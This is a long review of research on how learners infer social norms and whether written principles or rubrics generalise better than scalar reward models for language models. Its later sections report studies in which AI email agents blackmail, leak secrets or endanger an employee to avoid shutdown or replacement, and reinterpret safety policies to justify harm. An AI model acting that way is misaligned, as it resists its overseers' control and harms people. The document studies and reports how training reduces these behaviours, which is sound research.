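Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two causes of the false rules. Some arose by accident from conditions in the environment. Agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw them moving about when it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden then.

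Other false rules overlapped with real ones. Suppose our newcomer saw ten villagers each walk past the last apple on someone else's tree without picking it. They could be following a rule against taking the last apple, a rule against taking from someone else's tree, or both. If she treated the two rules separately, she would give each a probability of 0.96. An exact learner would account for the fact that either rule alone could explain all ten sightings. It would give each about 0.5 if the penalty for breaking both were no larger than for breaking one, or 0.76 if the penalties added up.

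Six of the 68 candidates count as errors in the table but follow from the real rule, so a newcomer that accepts them will behave no differently. For example, a cleaner who has to act when the river is 30 per cent dirty also has to act at 35 per cent.

The newcomer also missed a real rule, that farmers should pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay, and they often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the rule, and after 300 steps it gave the rule an average probability of only 0.4.

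In the second experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared communities whose experienced members followed all five rules with communities whose members followed none. The agents' combined reward kept rising in communities with the rules, but apple fields soon dried out in those without them. The duty to clean accounted for much of the benefit. Leaving apples alone in sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because nobody ate the apples that were saved.

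The third experiment gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. Three of the six agents knew the rules at the start. The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. This was partly because every ten steps each agent drew a new set of rules to follow, in proportion to its beliefs. An agent might therefore stop cleaning the river halfway through, which gave the others weaker evidence that cleaning was required.

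In the fourth, three agents started with no rules to copy. Each tried out rules it thought unlikely, the others took its compliance as evidence for those rules, and the group gradually agreed on a set. Many of the rules were pointless. A ban on moving when the river was more than 60 per cent dirty was among the most common, and seems to have appeared in eight of the 13 runs. (The paper prints "0.61%", which probably means 61 per cent, since one run in 13 is already 7.7 per cent.) A ban on moving while facing east was nearly as common. These agents wanted to comply with whatever the rules were, so a rule could persist even if nobody gained from it. Someone who learned that community's norms perfectly would know what its members expected of each other, but not what was good for any of them.

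### Why sharing lowers the cost

If it takes ten sightings to learn a rule, and five villagers share it, the newcomer needs to see each of them only twice. If each villager might follow a different rule, she needs ten sightings of each, fifty in total. She also learns nothing about a sixth villager whom she has never seen near an apple. In the simulation, letting each of the three experienced agents have its own rules would raise the number of yes/no unknowns from 68 to 204.

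Because a community's members share its rules, observing many people also helps to separate those rules from personal tastes. One villager who leaves an apple may not be hungry, but lack of hunger is a poor explanation when everyone leaves the same apples. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people understand norms this way, as influences on behaviour shared across agents.

The third experiment suggests that the pooling matters. All six agents followed the same prohibitions, so a newcomer had five others to learn from. The obligations depended on a role that only two agents had, so a newcomer to that role had only one. Limited observation is probably part of why the prohibitions lasted and the obligations did not, but it is hard to say how large a part because the rules were also redrawn every ten steps.

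Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also simplify the problem by having their learner assume that everyone else already knows the rules for certain. This is false when several newcomers are learning from each other, but without the assumption, the learner would have to infer what each agent believed about the rules, and perhaps what each believed about the others' beliefs.

### How few examples people need

People seem to learn rules from very little evidence. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain this with the "size principle" from research on word learning. If several hypotheses fit the examples, a learner should favour the one that covers the fewest cases, because the examples would be a suspicious coincidence under a broader one. For instance, if every forbidden act a child learns about involves someone causing harm, the child should suspect that the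 rule covers only causing harm. If it also covered allowing harm, some of the examples would probably have been of that kind.

The distinction between causing an outcome and allowing it concerns how the outcome came about, so a ranking of end states cannot express it. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people in the earlier experiments inferred from a single example of a violation that a rule forbade causing an outcome, but not allowing it. The size principle has little effect with only one example. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know forbid only causing an outcome, and expect the next one to do the same. If so, people learn this inductive bias from the rules they already know.

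Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. In a video, participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each described with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule. The study varied only the size of the group the four came from.

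If a group makes up a fraction β of the island's population, four violations from that group are (1/β)⁴ times as likely under a rule for the group alone as under a rule for everyone. A learner with no initial preference between the two rules would therefore favor the group rule by that ratio, which is 625 to 1 when β = 0.2.

| Size of the group | Predicted probability that the rule covers everyone | Participants who applied it to the other group |
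|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% (no second group on the island) | 50% | about 70% |

Participants changed their answers in the predicted direction, but they applied the rule far more widely than the model did. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also responded to group size, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone.

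Partington and colleagues interpret the gap as an initial bias towards inclusive rules. But a single bias shared by all the adults would not produce these numbers, because it would have to favour inclusive rules by about 240 to 1 to match the answers for the 20 per cent group and by only about 2 to 1 to match those for the 80 per cent group. Perhaps people differ in how strongly they expect rules to be general, or some of them answered carelessly. The experiment is good evidence that people use sampling information, but weaker evidence that they use it in the way this model describes.

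Four examples were enough partly because they were labeled and partly because participants had very few plausible rules to consider. Someone told "This is against the rule" learns that a rule exists and that this case breaks it, whereas the newcomer in the apple simulation had to infer both from what others chose to do.

### Whether rewards can capture norms

The first argument against learning norms as rewards is that following some norms requires memory. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an agent that moves back and forth through a middle state, with two norms that together require it to leave by the side opposite the one it entered from. Any Markov reward has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever the agent is in the middle, and that policy breaks the norms half the time.

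Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, use a more realistic example in which a robot looks after a sick person and should provide care only while it has consent. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, or sends no signal. The robot has to remember the latest signal, but the state shows only what happened at the last step.

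In each of 500 trials, Kasenberg and colleagues generated 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour, each 30 steps long, and applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. In every trial, the robot that followed the inferred reward did the wrong thing on between 30 and 70 per cent of steps, roughly as often as if it had tossed a coin.

The designers could have put the person's current wishes into the state, as with Ana's promise. For an unknown norm, however, Kasenberg and colleagues argue that knowing in advance which facts about the past it will depend on is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Recording everything would not help either, because complete histories never recur. They instead search for short formulas in temporal logic that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. The automaton built from such a formula then keeps track of the facts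 about the past that the norm depends on.

The argument seems right about Markov rewards, but it doesn't show that rewards in general are the problem. A reward machine with two memory states, "consent" and "no consent", could represent the robot's task. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that other methods might learn a reward and the necessary memory together. They also did not show their own method finding the consent rule. They say it could in principle, but the search would take a long time.

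### A norm as a penalty

Someone who favours history utilities can go further and write any norm as a penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function v that reads a history and returns 1 if the latest step violates the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Their formal model then subtracts the expected cost of violations from the ordinary reward:

R′(h) = R(s, a, s′) − Σ P(v | h) × C(v) × v(h),

where the sum runs over all the candidate norms and C(v) is the cost of violating v. Added up over time, this is a utility function over histories. As the encoding argument would lead us to expect, the rules give the agent no preference that such a utility could not express.

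One possible exception is Arnold and colleagues' proposal that an agent satisfy its norms as fully as it can, and pursue reward only among the options that remain. For a finite list of histories, a large enough penalty for breaking norms has the same effect. But if the agent faces gambles, then however large the penalty, a small enough risk of breaking a norm is worth taking for some extra reward. Strict priority for norms forbids taking that risk, so it violates the continuity condition of the utility theorem.

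The reply is therefore almost entirely correct about expressiveness, but it does not explain the fast learning. Suppose there are 1,000 apples on other people's land, and the newcomer sees villagers leave ten of them. If any set of apples could be the forbidden set, 2⁹⁹⁰ sets contain those ten. Half of these also contain the next apple she comes to, so if she found all the sets equally plausible, she would have no idea whether she may take it. The land rule corresponds to one of these sets and forbids the other 990 apples too. She can learn it from ten sightings only because she was already considering just a few possible rules.

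We can measure the advantage with the Occam bound from the ten-event world. Under the learner's initial beliefs, each rule in a system adds log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to its description, and each rule left out adds 0.07 bits. A system with five of the 68 rules takes about 26 bits, compared with 76 for the reward machine that tracked one promise. At 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, about 425 histories would be enough if someone labelled each one correctly as keeping or breaking the rules. Rewriting the five rules as penalties doesn't change this number if the learner considers only penalties of this form, but the guarantee no longer holds if it allows any penalty on any history.

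### Exceptions and conflicts

The same short list causes trouble when a rule has exceptions. Villagers might, for example, be allowed to take a neighbour's apples for a hungry child. Each time the newcomer sees someone do this, she multiplies the odds of the land rule by 0.68, which cancels about three-fifths of the evidence from one sighting of restraint. She will reject the rule if such cases are common enough and otherwise become certain of it without the exception, so either way she will not learn that hungry children matter. With the numbers above, her confidence will grow as long as villagers leave more than about 38 per cent of the apples they pass, because the model gives rule-breaking a high probability.

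Adding exceptions to the language makes the list of candidate rules longer. If each of the 68 rules could have either no exception or any one of ten, there would be 748 candidates. This would add only about 3.5 bits per rule, which is a small burden. The greater difficulty is that she has to see enough hungry children, and somebody has to think of hunger as a possible condition.

People often handle exceptions by thinking about what a rule is for. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot needs to do this too, and that it will need both common-sense inference and learning from data. The purpose of the land rule might be to protect people's livelihoods, in which case one apple for a child does little harm. But several purposes usually fit the same rule, so a learner that looks for purposes faces the same ambiguity as in the shopper example.

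Rules can also conflict. Arnold and colleagues give the example of using a fire hydrant during a severe drought, when restrictions on water use clash with the need to put out a fire. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents carry out obligations in the order they arise, which would be a poor policy if a fire broke out while an agent was washing the pavement. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, by Kasenberg and Scheutz, presents an algorithm that infers the relative importance of known norms from observed behaviour and gives each norm a numerical weight. The algorithm therefore needs examples of people choosing between norms as well as examples of compliance, and the data may contain no such choices for norms that rarely conflict.

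### Norms outside the language, and values that are not norms

None of the 68 candidate rules concerns promises, so a newcomer to a community that kept promises could never learn that rule by watching, and might accept several irrelevant rules that happened to fit. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their formulas can refer only to facts that someone has already chosen to represent, such as whether the person gave consent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that some norms, such as rituals, may be easier to learn as habits or skills than as rules. They suggest that language models could widen the vocabulary by judging behaviour against norms written in ordinary language, an approach the next case examines.

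Observing a community also shows only what its members do. Arnold and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy a $60 trinket for $30 or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. If the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent, stealing has the higher expected reward, and an observer who learns from such shoppers will learn to steal. Kasenberg and colleagues' formulas would have the same problem, because the behaviour of a community of shoplifters would satisfy the formula "leave without paying" very well. Labels such as "this is against the rule" would help if the person giving them disapproved of theft.

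Other moral judgments do not seem to come from rules already in force. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, asked people about using a new kind of fishing hook that would do harm if too many people adopted it. Their judgments depended on how many others wanted to use the hook and how many users it would take to cause harm. A model in which people ask "what if everyone did that?" predicted these judgments better than a model based on norms. Because the hook was new, people could not have learned a rule about it from others' past compliance.

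People also change how much they rely on rules. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of 13 realistic dilemmas, each with one option that followed a moral rule and another with a better balance of costs and benefits. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before making the next, and came to rely more on whichever approach had produced better results. A learner that recorded only the rules participants followed at the start would have made worse predictions by the end, even if it had identified every rule correctly.

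## Whether written principles generalise better than preference scores in language models

The newcomer in the apple simulation could learn only the rules that somebody had listed for her. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of human writing to predict text, can judge behaviour against almost any rule people can put into words. Developers also train such models to predict preferences without stating any rules, so researchers can compare the two approaches.

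A scalar reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between pairs of responses, as with the robot clips, except that the number applies to a whole text. A structured evaluator first answers several narrower questions, and a second step combines the answers. The questions may come from a list of named qualities such as accuracy, from a rubric (a checklist, often written for one prompt), or from a constitution (a short list of general principles).

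A comparison records which response won but not why. Suppose Ana compares letters of apology to her neighbour, and the more honest letter is usually also the longer one. A network could fit her choices by rewarding length, and would then score a long, evasive letter above a short, honest one. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a scalar model can fill this gap only with patterns from similar examples. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that a single number compresses different kinds of preference. It cites evidence that scalar models can fail outside their training distribution, but also describes them as strong practical baselines.

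### Predicting values from other values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise preference models for "indiscriminate flexibility". If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, such as those made under addiction, but someone has to decide which conditions count as distorting, and that can't be determined from the preferences alone.

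Edelman and colleagues also argue that nobody can collect preferences without a theory of what people value. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, and a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know that a choice between truth and kindness would be informative. Finding the events that belong in Ana's weekly report is difficult for much the same reason.

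They are almost as critical of values stated only as text. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction is consistent with supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Knowing how a model behaves with principles A and B also does not reveal how it will behave with A, B and C, so each correction may have unforeseen effects. Text can also contain slogans that signal loyalty to a political group more than they describe a value.

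Edelman and colleagues favour an alternative, "thick models of value", which restricts what can count as a value. One version accepts only what people regard as part of living well, and so excludes things they want for the sake of something else, such as wealth. Edelman and colleagues describe asking people what they would attend to in a hard choice, instead of which answer they prefer or which slogan they support. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. The experiments below compare learned scores with lists of qualities or with plain text, so they do not test this proposal directly.

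De Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a more specific argument for structure in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He could not have learned this from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions, so he inferred it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. A learner could do the same if it modelled people as wanting some things because they lead to others.

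In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to a woman called Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she has no other reason to want the vaccine, it is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner that knew her beliefs and her view of flu could also work out how she would value a treatment nobody has invented yet.

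De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function records that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because she values her health. This is true of a bare list of utilities, but inverse reinforcement learning usually combines rewards with a model of how the world works. A learner whose model included the effects of vaccines could attach the reward to avoiding flu. If it attached the reward to the vaccine instead, that would be another case of the ambiguity in the shopper example.

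The formula reduces the data needed only if most outcomes have no value for their own sake. If r(o) can take any value for every outcome, the formula is as unrestricted as a history utility. Ana's watering before the rain doesn't affect the tomatoes, or the neighbour's trust if he never finds out, so her reason for watering would have to be in r(o), and the learner would have to discover it separately. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies suggesting that people compute expected value, but these do not show that people have few basic values. He offers no experiment of his own, and leaves open what a machine should do when a person's values depend on false beliefs, as when someone smokes because he thinks it is harmless.

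### Named qualities against one learned score

An early direct comparison comes from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They drew 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, one of replies by an AI assistant and one of answers to questions that people had posted online. Their structured evaluator works as follows:

1. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, including factual accuracy, relevance and detail.
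2. The response's length becomes a fourteenth feature.
3. A statistical fit finds the 14 weights that best predict which response people preferred.

The structured evaluator's preference between two responses depends only on the differences between their 14 feature scores. By the same argument as for the payment plans, the VC dimension is at most about 14, however long the responses are. The scalar model started from Flan-T5-XL, a pretrained network with three billion adjustable parameters. Go and colleagues used the same pretrained network to rate the qualities in one version of the structured evaluator, so that version and the scalar model had the same data and starting knowledge.

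Go and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to move beyond the training distribution. A small language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, flaws in the evaluator are more likely to determine the choice. In one test, a separate reward model trained on more data stood in for the human judge, and its answers served as training data for the evaluators. Go and colleagues then checked whether the judge's score rose with the evaluator's as n increased, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that the two always rose together.

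In a second test, each evaluator picked the best of 16 responses, and another language model, Claude 2, compared the pick with a random response from the same batch.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation, assistant data | Rank correlation, online answers | Win rate, assistant data | Win rate, online answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, qualities rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| 14 weights, qualities rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
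| One learned score, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |

The structured evaluators did much better on rank correlation, though Go and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 and the others up to 256. The win rates are less clear. On the online answers, the two evaluators based on Flan-T5 differed by two percentage points, with standard errors of about four points each.

Go and colleagues also trained pairs of evaluators on separate halves of the data. Paired structured evaluators gave nearly the same scores once they had more than 500 comparisons, while paired scalar evaluators still disagreed at 10,000. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because two evaluators that always rewarded length would also agree perfectly.

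A further test by Go and colleagues casts doubt on how much the list of qualities contributed. They asked Flan-T5 to rate only "helpfulness", and that rating won 71 per cent of the time on the assistant data. The whole list added about three percentage points, less than the standard error of the difference. More than three-quarters of the advantage over the learned score therefore came from asking the model one broad question in words. The reference model trained on more data, which produces a single score, won 83 per cent of the time, more than either structured version.

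The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Readability had a weight of 0.18 when GPT-3.5 rated the responses and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did, although the human preferences were the same. The qualities overlap, so different combinations of weights can fit the data about equally well.

### Recovering principles from preferences

Go and colleagues chose their qualities in advance. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose the principles:

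1. Show the model each pair of responses along with the human preference, and ask for principles that would explain it.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Ask the model which response each principle favours in every comparison, and count how often that agrees with the human choice.
4. Keep the principles with the best record, and discard any that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons.

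A language model then uses the resulting list of principles to judge new pairs. Thirty comparisons were often enough to recover three invented principles, such as a preference for lemon over raspberry ice cream. For human judgments, Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others from the same dataset. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often when it used the list as when it chose the better response without it. The list made the preferences easier to inspect but did not improve the predictions.

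Findeis and colleagues then reversed every human judgment. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed judgments 27 per cent of the time without a list of principles, and 66 per cent with a list derived from them. When the list was derived from 324 comparisons, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. A short list can therefore override much of what a model would otherwise prefer. But if there were no ties, GPT-4o would have scored 73 and 66 per cent by always choosing the response it would normally reject. The lists of specific principles were somewhat less accurate than that one simple instruction.

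A reward model fine-tuned on the same small amount of data did worse than the lists of principles. Findeis and colleagues accept that one fine-tuned on extensive data might do better. Their test also stays within one dataset, so it shows that a list can work with little data but not that it would still work on a different subject.

People make mistakes and disagree, so no short list will match all their answers, and this makes guarantees more expensive. Suppose a constitution consists of five principles from a fixed list of 1,000. There are about 8.3 × 10¹² such constitutions, and about 43 bits are enough to specify one. If one of them matched every answer, the Occam bound from the ten-event world would guarantee 95 per cent accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence, after about 655 comparisons. If the best one matches only some of the answers, guaranteeing that its accuracy on new comparisons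 is no more than five points below its accuracy on the old ones takes

(ln(8.3 × 10¹²) + ln 20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 6,550

comparisons. A good list may need far fewer in practice, but the shortness of a constitution does not by itself explain success with 65.

The principles also inherit the ambiguity of the preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which is not Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, points out that one choice may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. For Ana's letters, "prefer the longer letter" and "prefer the more honest letter" would both pass the filter. A person could see both on the list and delete one, which she could not do with a scalar model. The 10 per cent threshold creates a different problem, because it would remove a principle about promises unless promises mattered in at least one comparison in ten.

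### Rubrics that help and rubrics that mislead

Rubrics are more specific than constitutions, because an evaluator can write new questions for each prompt. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether rubrics help a model that writes its own. They trained two judges, based on Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 comparisons from one dataset and tested them on other datasets. With or without rubrics, the judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so the baseline was already more structured than a scalar score.

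On average, the models' own rubrics made little difference. Kawabata and Sugawara then had GPT-5 grade the rubrics, and looked at 300 comparisons for which a model had written at least one good rubric and one bad one.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B judge correct | Qwen3-8B judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

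Bad rubrics hurt about as much as good ones helped. The experiment probably exaggerates how much a judge could gain by selecting good rubrics, because GPT-5 graded them partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the other one, and nobody would know which response was preferred in a new pair.

Kawabata and Sugawara propose a remedy that uses only the original comparisons. For each comparison, a model writes 16 rubrics, and they measure whether each rubric moves the judge towards the right or wrong answer. They then train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. Judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics had an average accuracy over four benchmarks of 55.0 per cent for Tulu3 and 74.7 per cent for Qwen3. The new method raised these to 58.3 and 78.5 per cent. This is the best evidence here that structure can help on unfamiliar data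 without additional human labels, although the gain is modest and the method takes more computation.

Rubrics from a model four times as large raised Tulu3's average to 70.4 per cent and Qwen3's to 78.4 per cent. Tulu3, the weaker judge, gained much more, which suggests that the rubrics supplied the larger model's knowledge as well as organising the judge's own.

*CDRRM* (2026) reports that earlier methods often produced coarse and overlapping rubrics. Overlap matters if the evaluator adds up the answers. A checklist with three differently worded questions about whether a letter was polite, and one about whether it was honest, would give politeness three times the weight of honesty, even though nobody chose that weighting.

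### Training on reasons as well as examples

Researchers can also use principles to train the model that acts, instead of the reward model that scores it. The experiments below mostly compare examples of good behaviour with examples that include reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that written reasons can determine which value a model generalises when its training examples fit more than one. They trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in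 art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

They then tested the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training examples were short conversations, quite different from this test. Training on documents about the desired principles and then on examples reduced harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Without the documents, training on examples that included written reasoning reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent.

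This comparison does not control for the total amount of data, because the documents added 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). The documents also discussed self-preservation, the motive that the test was designed to provoke, so only the form of the test was new to the model. The advantage did not always last, either. As Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, one model trained on examples with reasoning caught up, and both versions came close to zero. Beyond that point, the test is too easy to show which is better.

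A more controlled comparison used three documents with the same five rules and equal amounts of training data. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third added detailed subrules. Both longer versions generalised better than the rules alone. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action, in 20 per cent of cases for one model and 6 per cent for the other. Explanations reduced these rates to 2 and 0 per cent, and subrules reduced them to 12 and 2 per cent. Adding subrules is therefore an alternative to explaining the reasons, though apparently a less effective one against this kind of failure.

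In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked on similar failures, including blackmail by a model trying to avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of data.

| Further training | Harmful behaviour in three test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
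| Similar data, with fuller ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not have this wider benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

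However, advice alone was not enough. A model drafted each response in the data, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the principles, because a second draft may be better for reasons unrelated to the constitution. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

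They also tried to select good training examples with the preference model that Anthropic was using for reinforcement learning. This worked worse than asking a language model whether the assistant had avoided the harmful action. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. This is an example of a preference score failing in unfamiliar situations, although the written criterion, which produced the 15 per cent in the table, did not do well either.

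Principles might also help after training, if a model could follow new ones on request. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about principles supplied with the prompt. These models followed principles they had not been trained on better than models that were simply given the principles as instructions, including in finance and medicine, which the training had not covered. The study compared two ways of using written principles, so it does not show that either is better than a learned score.

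Models can generalise widely from examples without any stated principle, and not always for the better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites findings that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more broadly. The cheese experiment suggests that reasons help by influencing which of the possible generalisations a model adopts.

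### Whether pretraining already supplies the bias

Someone who favours unstructured scores can reply that, before a reward model is trained on any comparisons, it has already learned from human writing what people tend to like and how they argue about it. In the terms of the ten-event world, pretraining provides a language in which common human preferences have short descriptions. A few comparisons might be enough to identify one, without anyone writing a list.

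Several results support this. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's original judgments about as often without principles as with them. In Kawabata and Sugawara's tests, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 75.0 per cent before training on preferences and 74.7 per cent after training on 5,000 comparisons. In Go and colleagues' experiment, Flan-T5's single rating of helpfulness predicted good responses better than the score the same network learned from thousands of comparisons. They suspect that their dataset was too small for the learned score, whereas the rating could draw on everything the network had learned in earlier training.

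That last result is also evidence against the simplest form of the reply. Both evaluators began with the same pretrained knowledge, but the one that answered a question in words made better use of it. A network may contain a useful bias that doesn't emerge when it is trained to produce a single score from a modest dataset. The network was small by present standards, and a larger one might not show this difference.

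The bias also helps only with preferences like those in the training text. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the judgments, GPT-4o followed the new principles fairly well, but GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with them. The principles described the reversed preferences briefly enough, but GPT-3.5 could not apply them against its own tendencies. Kutasov and colleagues think pretraining caused part of the problem they were trying to fix. Many stories about AI depict it as dangerous, and where safety training had not prepared Claude, it seemed to fall back on expectations learned from such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

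The number of comparisons needed to learn a preference score also depends on which responses are compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study the common practice of generating N responses and pairing the best with a worse one. With a larger N, the differences in quality are greater and each comparison is more informative, but fewer comparisons involve two middling responses. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are plentiful.

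Their analysis also shows what the score means. Let F be the share of ordinary responses that are no better than a given response. If there are many possible responses, no ties, and an independently drawn rejected response, their formula for the learned score comes to approximately

r = (N − 1) ln F + constant.

The score ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between scores depend on N. The best response scores 0.69 above the median one if N = 2 and 10.4 above it if N = 16, even though the preferences are the same. Like Ana's error-free comparisons, such a score doesn't determine how much better one response is than another, even with unlimited data. A structured evaluator whose weights come from the same data has the same problem.

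### From short texts to long histories

Most of these evaluators judged responses short enough for a person or model to read in a minute or two. Go and colleagues used only exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The evaluators could see everything relevant to the judgment, and they judged qualities of the text itself, such as accuracy or detail. Whether Ana keeps a promise over a week depends instead on what she does during that week, which a single exchange would not show.

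The principle "keep your promises", like a reward machine, covers histories of any length. But a human or automated judge has to apply it by finding every promise in the history and checking what became of it. Small chances of error add up over many promises. A judge that is right about each promise 95 per cent of the time will probably get at least one of 20 wrong, if its mistakes are independent. A shorter or clearer principle would not help if the judge overlooked a promise in the middle of a long record.

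An evaluator may also combine its answers in an unsuitable way. Fourteen weighted qualities can express that accuracy matters more than length, but not that accuracy matters only when the reader will rely on the text. A weighted list of the days on which Ana watered, like a sum of daily rewards, could not represent her view of half-kept promises. The list would need a separate feature for half-kept promises. Someone would have to think of that feature, and the judge would have to recognise it.

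The tests with company emails come closest to histories, because the model has to use tools and gather information about its situation as it goes. They also show a risk of relying on short texts. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues say it was enough for models used mainly for chat. It did not prevent blackmail once models could act. Training on principles and reasons carried over better, but the tests measure only whether a model takes one of a few plainly harmful actions. A model could pass them all and still be unable to rank a month in which it kept most of its commitments against one in which it made fewer and kept them all.
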